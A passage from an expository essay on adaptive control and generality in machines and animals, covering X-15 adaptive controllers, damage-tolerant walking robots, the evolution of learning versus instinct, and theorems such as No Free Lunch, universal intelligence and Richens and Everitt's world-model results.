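This is never positive, so V cannot grow, however large the command or the value of γ. The proof assumes that k is constant after the damage, that its sign is known, and that the control surfaces can always move as far and as fast as the controller requires, which the X-15's could not do.

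Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky dealt with that last condition in a 2008 conference paper, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*. Their controller starts from a gain schedule and adds an adaptive part, which calculates how much of the error comes from surfaces reaching their limits and adapts only to the rest. They simulated the electrical fault as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand control surface. With a reconstruction of the MH-96, the simulated aircraft drifted, spun and oscillated much as the real one did, but unlike the real one it never came out of the spin. With the newer controller, it recovered and finished the manoeuvre.

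They concluded that all 200 or so X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller, but the simulation cannot support that conclusion. It tested only one guess at how the fault affected the controls, and left out the confusing instrument and the silence from the ground. Other proofs also depend on conditions. Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky show in *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling* that a similar combination keeps its errors bounded when the commands vary slowly enough.

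NASA was cautious when it returned to adaptive control for its Space Launch System rocket. According to NASA (2015), a fixed-gain controller provides the basic control, and an adaptive part makes it respond more strongly when the rocket strays too far and less strongly to unwanted oscillations. In 2013, engineers tested the system on a fighter aircraft over more than 100 rocket-like trajectories.

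All these controllers need designers who know which number might have to change. The machine then finds its value.

### Trying out prepared gaits

A six-legged robot that has lost a leg needs a different way of walking, which adjusting a gain won't provide. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) gave their robot a large collection of gaits to choose from.

Each gait had 36 settings for the size and timing of the joint movements, far too many to search on a real robot. The researchers therefore simulated millions of gaits on an intact robot and sorted them by how much of the time each leg touched the ground. Five values for each of six legs give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, and the finished map held the best gait found for about 13,000 of them.

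When the real robot slows down, it picks the gait with the most promising estimate, tries it and measures its speed with a camera. It then revises its estimates for that gait and for similar ones. If a gait that relies heavily on the missing leg fails, the robot also lowers its estimates for other gaits that rely on that leg, without trying them. The search stops when a gait's measured speed exceeds 90% of the best speed predicted for any gait in the map.

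The median speeds, in metres per second, were:

| Condition | Standard hand-designed gait | Gait found by the search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

Recovery from the four kinds of unrepaired damage took a median of 66 seconds and eight trials. The same method let a robot arm with eight joints drop a ball into a bin despite 14 kinds of damage, usually in under 30 seconds.

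The robot never diagnosed the damage, and nobody had listed the possible kinds of damage for it, so the method goes well beyond adjusting a gain. People fixed the goal (speed) and the stock of gaits in advance. They also chose how to sort the gaits, but the results were much the same when Cully and colleagues picked the sorting measures at random from a list of 63. The stock was essential, since a standard search through the 36 settings without the map found no gait that worked.

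The method also needs time and a harmless way to fail. A small walking robot can safely stumble eight times in a minute, but the X-15 had only 17 seconds to adapt.

### Inferring the conditions from recent movement

A robot that steps onto a slippery surface has a fraction of a second to respond. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) did all the trial and error in simulation in *RMA* (rapid motor adaptation). They trained a neural network to walk under many random combinations of payload, friction, motor strength and ground height. During training, another network compressed the true values of these conditions from 17 numbers into eight, which the walking network received as input.

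Nobody can supply those values on a real hillside, so the researchers trained another network to estimate the eight numbers from the last half second of commands and movements. If the legs keep moving less than commanded, for instance, the robot may be carrying something heavy. The networks don't change after training. The robot adapts because the estimating network updates the eight numbers about ten times a second and the walking network responds to them.

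In simulated tests slightly harsher than its training, the robot succeeded in 73.5% of runs. A network that received the true conditions succeeded in 76.2%, and one trained to cope with the same range of conditions without estimating them succeeded in 62.4%. The real robot, which weighs about 12 kg, could carry a 12 kg load with a high success rate, although the heaviest load in training was 6 kg. It got down a flight of steps in 70% of attempts without having trained on stairs. The indoor tests had only five trials each, so a single run changes the success rate by 20 percentage points.

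Kumar and colleagues wrote that the training situations should include whatever the robot will encounter. Later researchers have mostly tried to meet that condition by training on an enormous range of situations, and above all by varying the robot itself.

A controller that adapts to different four-rotor drones can be very small. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained a separate controller for each of 1,000 simulated drones, then trained one network to imitate them all. The network has 2,084 adjustable numbers, and one laptop can do all the training in about a day and a half. It flew ten real drones weighing from 32 g to 2.4 kg, with different motors, frames and propellers, and adapted to each within milliseconds.

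*Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) used about 1,000 simulated walking robots and found that controllers trained on more of them did better on new ones. The paper presents this as preliminary evidence of a general trend. *Multi-Embodiment Locomotion at Scale with extreme Embodiment Randomization* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2025) started from 50 robot designs with two, four or six legs and generated up to 10 million variations, making them more extreme as the controller improved. Controllers from both studies worked on real robots without further training.

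In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) of the company Skild AI trained one controller on about 100,000 computer-generated robots with two or four legs, some of them on wheels. They gave it a much longer memory, of up to about 18 seconds, which can include earlier falls. They then tested it on simulations of ten commercial and research robots that were not in the training set, scoring how far each robot got towards a goal, with 1 as the maximum. The controller averaged 0.96 straight away and 0.98 after five seconds of practice. Controllers trained specially for each robot averaged 0.99.

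Then they damaged real robots. When they locked one knee of a four-legged robot, it first tipped forwards, and after two or three seconds it walked on the other three legs. When they locked the wheels of a rolling robot, it began to step. A two-legged robot with no ankle motors fell at first but walked steadily on its third attempt. With its lower legs cut off, a robot stepped on the spot until it found that large swings of the thigh would carry it along on its knees. (The paper gives the time this took as 7 to 8 seconds in one place and tens of seconds in another.)

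Humanoid robots are a harder case because their controllers must manage posture and arms as well as walking. Xue, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion*, ran one controller on seven real humanoids without retraining it. Across twelve simulated humanoids, it reached about 85% of the performance of specialised controllers. After further training on a particular robot, it beat the specialised controller by up to 10%.

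### Can the range of training be wide enough?

Each of these methods works within a family of changes that somebody chose. For gain scheduling the family is a table of flight conditions, and for the MIT rule it is the possible values of one gain. The six-legged robot has a set of gaits, and the newer controllers have a program that generates bodies. For example, the generator for Xue and colleagues' humanoid controller varies masses, lengths and the angle of the hip joint. It can also freeze joints in the waist, arms and head, so that a robot has between 12 and 32 working joints, but every robot has two legs with six working joints each.

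One can reply that the limit stops mattering once the family is wide enough. Eschmann and colleagues aim for a training range that covers virtually every realistic drone. This looks achievable for drones because a few quantities, such as thrust-to-weight ratio and motor delay, capture most of the information a controller needs. Nine of the ten real drones fell inside the training range, and the tenth, which had a flexible frame, also flew.

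LocoFormer supports the reply more strongly, because it succeeded with some bodies its generator never produced, including a three-legged robot and one on stilts longer than any it had generated. This is probably because the controller had learned to work out from recent movements what each joint can still do, which applies beyond the bodies it trained on. A locked knee is a new kind of damage, but it shows up as a familiar problem, a joint that does not follow its commands.

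Variety in training was not enough on its own, however. Liu and colleagues gave an older type of network the same training, and it averaged only 0.37. Another controller received a description of each robot's body but had a memory of little more than a second, and it averaged 0.78. Training across the wide range also took 500 times as much computing as training a single-robot controller, which is worthwhile for somebody with thousands of kinds of robot but not for somebody with one.

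The newest work still relies partly on robot-specific components. In *X-WBC* (September 2026), Zhang, Gu and Zhang trained a controller on nine simulated humanoids and used it on four real ones. One part, shared by all the robots, represents human movements, and a separate module for each robot turns these into commands. Training on several robots together made them follow the movements more accurately. But this design suggests that people would have to add a module for each new body, which LocoFormer does not require.

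LocoFormer's adaptability does not extend to new tasks. Training rewarded it for following commands about speed and direction. It can therefore find a way to walk on its knees, but a person or another program must decide where it should walk and whether a robot with no lower legs should walk at all. To learn to make these decisions, it would need training on a wider range of tasks rather than bodies, and tasks are much harder to generate. A physics simulator can produce a million bodies by varying masses, lengths and friction, but nobody has a comparable list of the things that can happen to a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen.

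Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they designed their range of robots by hand and that doing the same for other skills might be hard. They suggest that large language models could generate the training tasks instead. The controller could then remain quite specialised, but it would rely on a more general system to predict the situations it might encounter.

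## When does learning pay better than fixed behaviour?

Animals inherit some of their behaviour and learn the rest, and biologists have worked out when each is likely to evolve. A changing environment doesn't always favour learning, because change can make both instinct and experience useless. In 1991 the biologist David Stephens published a model that separates predictability between generations from predictability within a lifetime. *On the Evolution of Learning* (Bergman and Feldman, 1994) summarises the conclusion that learning has an advantage when events change between generations but are regular within one.

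### Two kinds of predictability

Suppose an animal makes 20 choices in its life, each between two foods, only one of which is good. A learner spends its first 4 choices on guesses and gets 2 right on average. It then gets 90% of the other 16 right:

learner's score = (4 × 0.5) + (16 × 0.9) = 16.4

An animal with an inborn preference does not need to guess. If its preference is right for a share p of the choices, it scores 20p, so it beats the learner only if p is above 82% (16.4/20). If experience is less reliable and the learner gets only 60% of its choices right after the guesses, the learner scores 11.6 and the threshold falls to 58%.

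Natural selection fitted the inborn preference to the conditions of earlier generations, so p depends on how closely the animal's own conditions resemble theirs. The learner's 90% or 60% depends on how well the early part of its life predicts the rest. The four combinations give these scores:

| Between generations | Within a lifetime | Inborn preference | Learner | Which pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
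| Predictable (p = 95%) | Predictable (90%) | 19 | 16.4 | Inborn preference |
| Predictable (p = 95%) | Unpredictable (60%) | 19 | 11.6 | Inborn preference |
| Unpredictable (p = 55%) | Predictable (90%) | 11 | 16.4 | Learning |
| Unpredictable (p = 55%) | Unpredictable (60%) | 11 | 11.6 | Almost equal |

In the first row learning works, but the learner wastes choices discovering a preference its rival was born with. In the last row the learner's lead is so small that the burden of a slightly bigger brain could cancel it. Even a learner that made no mistakes after its four guesses would score only 18, so an inborn preference that is right more than 90% of the time beats any such learner. A crane's load chart is an example of a fixed rule this reliable.

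A longer life favours learning because guesses make up a smaller share of the choices. With 200 choices instead of 20, the threshold rises from 82% to 89%. Change during life lowers the threshold. If the good food switches after every 10 choices and the learner has to start again with four guesses, it scores 14.8 out of 20 and the threshold is 74%. With a switch after every 5 choices, the threshold is 58%.

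Simulated evolution shows the same limit. In *Environmental variability and network structure determine the optimal plasticity mechanisms* (2023), simulated agents evolved faster learning as switching between two environments sped up, but only to a point. Beyond that, they evolved slower learning or none, and behaved in a way that suited the average of the two environments. Very noisy rewards could also stop learning from evolving, because the agents lost more by following misleading signals than by ignoring the changes.

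### Breeding fruit flies to learn

*Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference* (Dunlap and Stephens, 2009) tested the theory on live fruit flies, using a method described in *Experimental evolution, behavior and genetics* (Versace, 2015). Female flies first encounter two smells, one paired with unpleasant food. Later they choose where to lay their eggs, and a fly that remembers the bad food will tend to avoid its smell. The experimenters decide which eggs produce the next generation, so they control which egg-laying choice succeeds.

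This let them separately control how often the earlier taste pointed to the right choice (the reliability of experience) and how often the same choice was right regardless of experience (the fixity of the best action). If experience is right 90% of the time and the usual best choice is right 60% of the time, a fly does better by learning. If the figures are reversed, it does better by ignoring what it tasted.

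The experiment ran for 30 generations. Dunlap's doctoral thesis, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009), reports that whether learning evolved depended on the interaction between how reliable experience was and how often the best choice changed, as the theory predicts. Knowing only one of these would not have been enough to predict the result.

Evolved learning can be narrow or fairly general. Dunlap and Stephens (2014), in *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, varied the reliability of smells and colours over 40 generations of flies. Populations in which smell had been reliable became better at learning about smells than about colours, and those in which colour had been reliable showed the reverse. But Kawecki, in *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning*, reviews an experiment with a broader result. His laboratory selected flies for remembering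 which of two fruit juices had been bitter, and switched the good juice between generations. Within two dozen generations the flies were clearly better at this task. They were also better at avoiding a smell that came with violent shaking, which involved a different behaviour and a different sense.

One result fits the simple theory less well. Mery and Kawecki found in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference* that flies could evolve better learning even when the same fruit was the right choice in every generation. This is probably because their inborn preferences were weak at the start. According to Kawecki, the flies initially laid about 57% of their eggs on orange when it was the better choice, and only 40% on pineapple when that was better. In the example above, a learner with good information would easily beat either preference. Learning would then lose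 its advantage only after a strong preference had evolved.

The chance to learn also slowed the evolution of a preference for orange and sped up the evolution of a preference for pineapple. Kawecki proposes that learning helped the flies that liked orange less catch up with the others, which left natural selection with smaller differences to act on. Among flies that disliked pineapple, those with the mildest dislike were the most likely to try it and learn that it was good, so learning made the differences larger.

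Such experiments do not always work. In *Directional selection failed to produce changes in olfactory Y-maze learning and memory*, selection changed how flies climbed but not how they learned. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, describe a consensus that the predictability and timescale of change are crucial, but note that few studies have tested this directly and that the definition of "change" varies between models. The evidence therefore supports the direction of Stephens's argument better than any particular threshold.

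### Do bigger brains help in new places?

People have released many birds outside their native range, which gives biologists a rough test of whether flexible behaviour helps in an unfamiliar environment. In a database of 645 introductions of 195 species, birds with larger brains for their body size were more likely to establish themselves. The analysis accounted for how much effort people had put into each introduction and for the tendency of related species to resemble each other. Larger-brained species also invented new behaviours more often, which may be how a larger brain helps.

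Amphibians and reptiles show a similar pattern. *Smart Moves* found that introduced species with larger brains relative to their body size had been more successful in six of seven world regions. In Australasia the smaller-brained species did better, possibly because food was too scarce to support an organ that uses so much energy. Larger brains also seem to help animals in familiar places. *Big-brained birds survive better in nature* found lower death rates among larger-brained birds, using data from more than 300 natural populations of 220 species.

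Some narrower comparisons find no link between brain size and success in new places. In *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success*, relative brain size did not predict which parrots established breeding populations in the mainland United States (p = 0.341). The only significant factor was how long ago people had first introduced the species. The analysis was cursory, as the paper acknowledges, and covered only one group of birds, most of which have large brains. *How to behave when marooned* lists a study of 40 crow and raven species in which brain size did not predict the ability to colonise islands, but also a study of more than 1,900 bird species that found larger brains on islands.

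It is harder to show that changeable environments caused large brains to evolve. Sayol, Maspons and colleagues (2016), in *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds*, compared over 1,200 species and found larger brains where the environment varied more. Their reconstruction is consistent with larger brains evolving after birds moved into more seasonal regions, but they also consider that the birds may have had large brains before they moved. Research reported by Birding Wire supports the second possibility. It found that large brains helped birds survive in variable habitats but had often evolved in stable ones. Carlos Botero, one of the researchers, acknowledges that brain size is an imperfect measure of cognition.

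The introductions are better evidence than the global comparisons because the birds' brain size evolved before they arrived. But people did not choose the birds at random, and a large brain may go with other traits that help a species survive, such as a long life. The studies make it likely that flexible behaviour helps in new places, but they cannot separate the effect of learning from the other effects of a large brain.

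### The price of learning, and some cheaper alternatives

Learning takes time and energy, and a learner makes mistakes that an animal with the right instinct would avoid. Learners also start out ignorant, so the young may be vulnerable for a long time or depend on their parents. The neural tissue needed for learning uses a lot of energy even when idle. Kawecki gives the example of the human brain, which makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest. In infants, the share can reach 50%.

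In fruit flies, better learning came with disadvantages other than making mistakes. In the populations that Kawecki's laboratory selected for learning, females lived 15% shorter lives than control females, and males 10% shorter lives than control males. This may not matter much in nature, where flies rarely reach old age. A more serious disadvantage appeared when the researchers put larvae in vials with a competing white-eyed strain and too little food. Control flies made up about 80% of the survivors in their vials, but the better learners made up only about 55% in theirs. Conversely, flies that had evolved to grow on poor food were worse at learning.

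Because learning has these drawbacks, a less demanding way of coping with change may be better, such as a fixed response to a cue. Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers*, give the example of the water flea, which grows a protective helmet and tail spine when it detects chemicals from a predator, without having to learn that predators are dangerous. Like gain scheduling in an aircraft, such a response works only for conditions that the cue identifies and for which a response already exists.

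Another alternative is to hedge by producing varied offspring. Suppose a desert plant's seeds each produce ten new seeds if they sprout in a wet year and none if they sprout in a dry one. If all of them sprout at once, the first dry year ends the line. If half sprout each year and the rest survive in the soil, the number of seeds grows 5.5-fold in a wet year and halves in a dry one, so it grows 2.75-fold over one of each. The plant needs no information about the weather, but half its seeds stay dormant in each wet year and half die in each dry one. Fruit flies may also cope with unpredictability through reproduction. In *Environmental predictability drives different routes to adaptation*, predictable temperature changes favoured better survival in heat, while unpredictable ones favoured changes in how the flies reproduced.

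Many animals combine instinct with learning. Raine (2009), in *Cognitive Ecology*, describes butterflies that find common green host plants by an inborn bias but can learn to look for rare red ones, so they mostly avoid the drawbacks of learning unless they need it. Bumblebees may keep an inborn preference for certain flower colours while their surroundings stay the same and drop it when things change, according to *Biologist Aimee Dunlap discusses research on the ecology and evolution of learning* (University of Missouri–St. Louis, 2026). NASA's rocket controller similarly combines a fixed gain with an adaptive part.

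### What carries over to machines

The two kinds of predictability also affect how neural networks learn. Ku and colleagues studied small transformers, the type of network behind large language models. A transformer can store knowledge permanently in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, or it can use examples in its prompt without changing its weights. The researchers compare the first to genetic evolution and the second to flexibility within a lifetime.

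In one experiment, each of 1,623 written characters had a hidden label, 0 or 1. The network saw two labelled characters and had to label a third image showing one of them. It could copy the label from the prompt or recall it from training. The researchers varied how often the labels in the prompt were correct and how often the hidden labels changed during training. They then tested whether the network copied or recalled when the prompt contradicted its training. Stable labels generally favoured recall, while changing labels and reliable prompts favoured copying.

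When the prompts were always correct, the network kept using them even if the hidden labels never changed. An animal species, by contrast, would tend to lose an ability it no longer needed if maintaining it took resources. Ku and colleagues suggest that a transformer may need almost no resources to maintain its ability to use the prompt, or that storing the answers in its weights may be too hard to learn. The second explanation is plausible here, since copying one label is simpler than memorising 1,623.

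Copying between machines makes a bigger difference. If one machine makes the four guesses in the earlier example and passes on what it learned to 999 others, each of those gets 90% of all 20 choices right and scores 18. A fixed rule then has to be right almost 90% of the time to match learning, instead of 82%. Animals copy each other too, but they cannot transfer the whole contents of a brain. The advantage disappears if every machine works under different conditions, because one machine's experience may then mislead the rest. In biologists' models, copying works well while most animals check the environment for themselves, but if nearly all of them copy, few notice when conditions change. Fleets of machines could have the same problem.

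People can also redesign a machine, whereas an animal species has to wait for selection over generations. If a town changes the meaning of a road marking once a year, a car maker can send out a new fixed rule each time, and the car does not have to learn anything. The time between updates is therefore a machine's equivalent of a generation. Learning in use is most useful when conditions change faster than people can update the machine, such as when a lorry overturns in the next lane.

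The thresholds rely on average scores, which is reasonable for natural selection because a species can survive the deaths of many individuals. But an engineer may have to reject the design with the best average if its early mistakes could kill somebody, as they could if a crane learned its limits by tipping over. Engineers can avoid much of this danger by letting a machine make its mistakes in simulation, as they did with the walking robots.

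## What does mathematics say about the cost of generality and the need for it?

No machine can do better than other machines on every conceivable problem, but a machine can do well across the kinds of problem found in the real world. Other theorems, about the need for generality, show that a machine able to pursue enough different goals, or to cope with enough changes, must have learned a great deal about its environment. All these results rest on assumptions that real jobs only partly meet.

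### No method is best on every problem

By the 1990s, engineers were using general-purpose search methods, some of them modelled on natural selection, for many unrelated problems. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that no such method beats any other on average over all possible problems. In their setting, a problem f assigns a value to every option. A method a tries m different options, and can choose each one in the light of the values it has found so far. If d is the list of values it finds, then for any two methods:

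Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂)

Because the sum runs over every possible f, any measure of success that depends only on d has the same average for both methods, even if one picks options at random.

Three drilling sites are enough to show why. Suppose sites A, B and C lie in a row, each with or without ore, and a machine may drill at two of them. One search assumes that ore comes in clusters. It drills at A, then moves next door to B if it found ore and away to C if it did not. Another search assumes that ore alternates, so it goes from A to C after finding ore and to B after finding none. The number of sites where each finds ore is:

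| Where the ore is | Clustering search | Alternating search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nowhere | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 1 |
| C only | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 2 | 1 |
| B and C | 1 | 1 |
| A, B and C | 2 | 2 |
| B only | 0 | 1 |
| A and C | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 8 |

The totals match because the result at A gives no information about B or C. Whether or not A has ore, each untried site has ore in exactly half of the remaining arrangements.

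Adaptation does not avoid this trade-off. Wolpert and Macready proved a similar theorem for problems that change during the search, so a method that performs better than another on some patterns of change must perform worse, on average, on the rest.

In *Learning, Social Intelligence and the Turing Test*, Edmonds and Gershenson (2012) used these theorems to draw the sweeping conclusion that general intelligence does not exist. They argued that for every algorithm there are problems on which another, possibly simpler, algorithm would do better, so different intelligences suit different problems.

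### Why broad competence is still possible

That conclusion follows only if every possible problem counts equally, but ore usually lies in continuous bodies. If the two arrangements with a gap or an isolated patch in the middle (the last two in the table) never occur, the clustering search finds ore at 7 sites and the alternating search at 5. The clustering search does better because the arrangements it handles badly are the ones left out.

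Kolmogorov complexity makes the idea of structure precise. It is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that outputs the data. A million zeros need only a short program, whereas the results of a million coin tosses almost always need a program about as long as the results. Patternless data are far more common than patterned data, since at most one in 512 bit strings of any given length has a program at least 10 bits shorter than the string. An average over all possible problems is therefore almost entirely an average over problems that nobody could learn.

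Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real data have structure. They used trained networks to compress the labels in a range of real datasets, which would be impossible if the labels were random. They also took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, rearranged them into "images" and gave them to networks designed for computer vision. The networks still generalised, although the tables had none of the spatial structure of a picture. This suggests that real problems share some structure even when they look unrelated.

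Wolpert and Macready had already seen a difficulty with this reply. Structure helps a method only if the method suits that particular structure. A world in which ore always alternated would be as orderly as ours, but the clustering search would do badly there. The methods again perform equally well when averaged over all possible kinds of structure.

The reply therefore needs a stronger assumption, that the world favours simple patterns. Under that assumption, *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that some learning methods are better than others on average, although its ideal methods are computable only in the limit. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the opposite assumption, that anything is equally likely to happen next, absurd in any real situation. It also acknowledges that the usual defence of induction is circular, since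 people expect patterns to continue because they have continued before. This worry applies just as much to specialised tools, since a crane's load chart, for example, is only useful if steel continues to behave as it did in the maker's tests.

Generality still has a cost, and part of it can be calculated. Suppose engineers have M finished models for a task, test them all on the same n examples and keep the best. With probability 1 − ε, a standard bound of the kind that Goldblum and colleagues use gives:

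true error ≤ measured error + √((ln M + ln(1/ε)) / 2n)

With 10,000 test examples and 95% confidence, the margin of error is 1.2 percentage points for one model picked in advance, 2.2 points for the best of 1,000 and 2.9 points for the best of a million. Considering many more models widens the margin only a little because it depends on the logarithm of their number. With only 100 examples, the margin is 12 points for one model and 22 points for the best of 1,000. An engineer who already knows which model suits the job therefore gains most when data are scarce.

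Goldblum and colleagues found that gains in accuracy quickly outweighed the penalty for choosing among models. Their argument gives reason to expect that one system can learn many real tasks. It doesn't show that the system will match a specialised tool on that tool's own task, and Edmonds and Gershenson may often be right on this narrower point.

### A formula for general intelligence

If problems should not count equally, a measure of general intelligence has to give them weights. *Universal Intelligence* turns Legg and Hutter's verbal definition into a formula that does this:

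Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, or more exactly the rule by which it chooses actions from what it has seen and done so far.
- μ is an environment, and the sum covers every environment that a computer program could generate.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity in bits, so each extra bit halves its weight.
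- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits and therefore weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. A specialist that gets full reward in the simplest one and nothing elsewhere scores 0.25. A generalist that gets 0.7 in all three scores more, at 0.7 × 13/32, or about 0.28. If it got only 0.6 in each, it would score about 0.24 and lose to the specialist. An agent's score therefore depends on both the range of environments it can handle and how well it does in each.

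The weights are open to dispute. A realistic simulation of a building site might need a program of millions of bits, so operating a crane perfectly there would add practically nothing to a machine's score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, as a reason for these weights. In any case, somebody buying a machine would want weights based on how often it will face each environment.

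Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because nobody can calculate K(μ) in general. Finding the shortest program that generates an environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time and others run for ever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can always distinguish the two. Finding a program of 500 bits shows that K is at most 500, but a shorter one may exist. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as "only asymptotically computable", which makes it hard to turn into a practical test.

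### How many responses a machine needs

The simplest result about the need for generality is the law of requisite variety, which can be proved just by counting. It was formulated in the 1950s by W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines.

Suppose six kinds of disturbance can affect a machine that has two responses, and different disturbances met by the same response give different outcomes. At least three disturbances must share a response, so however well the machine chooses, at least three outcomes are possible. With three responses the minimum is two, and the machine needs six responses to produce the same outcome every time. In general, the minimum number of outcomes is the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses, rounded up.

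The law's condition fails when a machine has a safe fallback, because one response then gives the same outcome, in the respect that matters, for many different disturbances. A crane's limiter blocks the movement whether the load is too heavy or the boom is too low, and in both cases the crane does not tip over. A car that stops in a fast lane may be safe or may cause a pile-up, depending on what is behind it, so it needs a larger set of responses.

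Ashby's law sets a minimum only for a machine's responses. A machine with a table of six disturbances and six responses could satisfy it without understanding anything or being able to learn. In 1970, Ashby and Roger Conant went further with the "good regulator theorem", which people often quote as proof that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. According to Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, the theorem shows only that there is a best controller that always responds to the same state in the same way, and such a controller might respond to every state in the same way.

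### What coping with change requires

Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that makes good decisions under enough distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model, a description of which things affect which others and how strongly. In their proof, they gradually change the conditions and record when the agent changes its decision.

Suppose a system decides each night whether to grit a road. Gritting costs 3 and leaving ice on the road costs 10, so it should grit whenever the probability of ice is above 30%. Now tell the system that vandals will ice the road on a random share q of nights. If the natural probability of ice is p, the new probability is q + (1 − q)p. An observer raises q gradually and finds that the system starts gritting when q passes 12.5%. The observer can then solve for p:

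p = (0.3 − 0.125) / (1 − 0.125) = 0.2

The system's decisions have revealed that ice normally forms on 20% of nights.

The same method can separate causes from correlations. People wear gloves on icy nights, so gloves help to predict ice. But if the observer announces that everybody will wear gloves tonight because of a fashion show, a good system will start gritting at the same value of q as before, while a system that relied only on the correlation would grit in response to the announcement. The good system's switching point will move if the observer instead announces that a machine will chill the road.

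Richens and Everitt showed that, for almost every decision problem of the type they studied, an observer could use such questions to reconstruct all the causal relations that affect the agent's success. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the reconstruction has roughly proportional errors and may miss weak causal links. They also proved the converse, that a good causal model is enough for choosing well under such shifts.

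The theorem holds only under demanding assumptions. The agent must cope with shifts in every relevant variable without practising under the new conditions. The theorem covers only decisions that do not change the environment, such as a doctor's assessment of a patient's risk, although Richens and Everitt expect it to extend further. They assume the agent knows which shift has occurred. This makes the theorem stronger, because an agent that has to discover the shift for itself needs at least as much knowledge.

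The six-legged robot does not meet these conditions, because it could try out gaits after losing a leg. An agent can therefore manage with a poorer causal model if it has time to make mistakes and can make them safely.

### What pursuing many goals requires

A machine may also need general intelligence because people keep giving it new tasks in the same environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned to predict its environment.

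They describe the environment by its states and by the probability P that a given action in one state leads to another. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as cleaning the kitchen and then returning to the charger, or a choice between sequences. Its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Theorem 1 states that an observer can then estimate every P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most:

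√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Some values of this limit are:

| True probability P | Failure rate δ | Goal depth n | Largest possible error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 10% | 51 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 5,001 | 0.0105 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 5,001 | 0.032 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 51 | 0.021 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 5,001 | 0.0021 |

An agent must know its environment accurately to pursue very long goals, even if its chance of success is only a tenth of the best possible. This guarantee of accuracy is much weaker for rare events. For goals of depth 51, the possible error for an event with a 1% probability is twice that probability, so a fairly capable agent may act as if the event never happened, which could matter a great deal if the event is a fatal accident.

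The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose a door opens on 60% of a robot's pushes, and an observer wants to learn this figure from the robot's behaviour. The observer asks the robot either to raise its left arm and then open the door at most k times in 25 pushes, or to raise its right arm and then open it more than k times. Raising an arm commits the robot to one goal before it pushes the door, so a capable robot will choose the goal it is more likely to achieve.

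The observer then repeats the offer with increasing values of k. The chance of at most k openings is 41% for k = 14 and 58% for k = 15, so the best choice changes from the right arm to the left at k = 15. Dividing 15 by 25 gives the probability of 0.6. A robot with a failure rate of 10% would also have to switch at k = 15. With a failure rate of 50% it could switch at 14, 15 or 16, so the observer's estimate would be between 0.56 and 0.64. Each push counts as two subgoals (pushing the door and getting the right result) and the arm adds one more, so 25 pushes make a goal of depth 51.

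Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of this procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. As the agents' training increased from 500 steps to 10,000, the average error of the estimates fell from about 0.155 to 0.031 for the deepest goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the estimates were still good if the agent did well on average. The experiment shows that an observer can recover an agent's learned model without looking inside the agent. It does not test whether agents without an explicit model acquire one, because all these agents already used a learned model to plan.

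Theorem 2 covers agents whose goals all concern the result of their next action. Such an agent needs to know which action is best but not how likely it is to work. If every action has the same chance of success, any choice is optimal, and an observer can't tell from the agent's choices whether that chance is 1% or 99%. An agent can therefore be perfect at immediate goals without a world model.

This suggests that a load limiter can be so simple because it checks one movement at a time and never has to plan a series of lifts. The comparison is loose, since a limiter isn't instructed to reach goals and its chart contains predictions that engineers made in advance. But it fits what happens in a deadlock, when freeing the crane may take several movements in the right order and the operator has to work them out.

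Adapting to a changed environment also takes strictly more knowledge than taking on new tasks in an unchanged one, according to an argument by Richens and colleagues. In a fixed environment, an agent can pursue any goal if it knows the probability of each result, even if it does not know which of two simultaneous events causes the other. It needs that causal knowledge when something interferes with one of the events.

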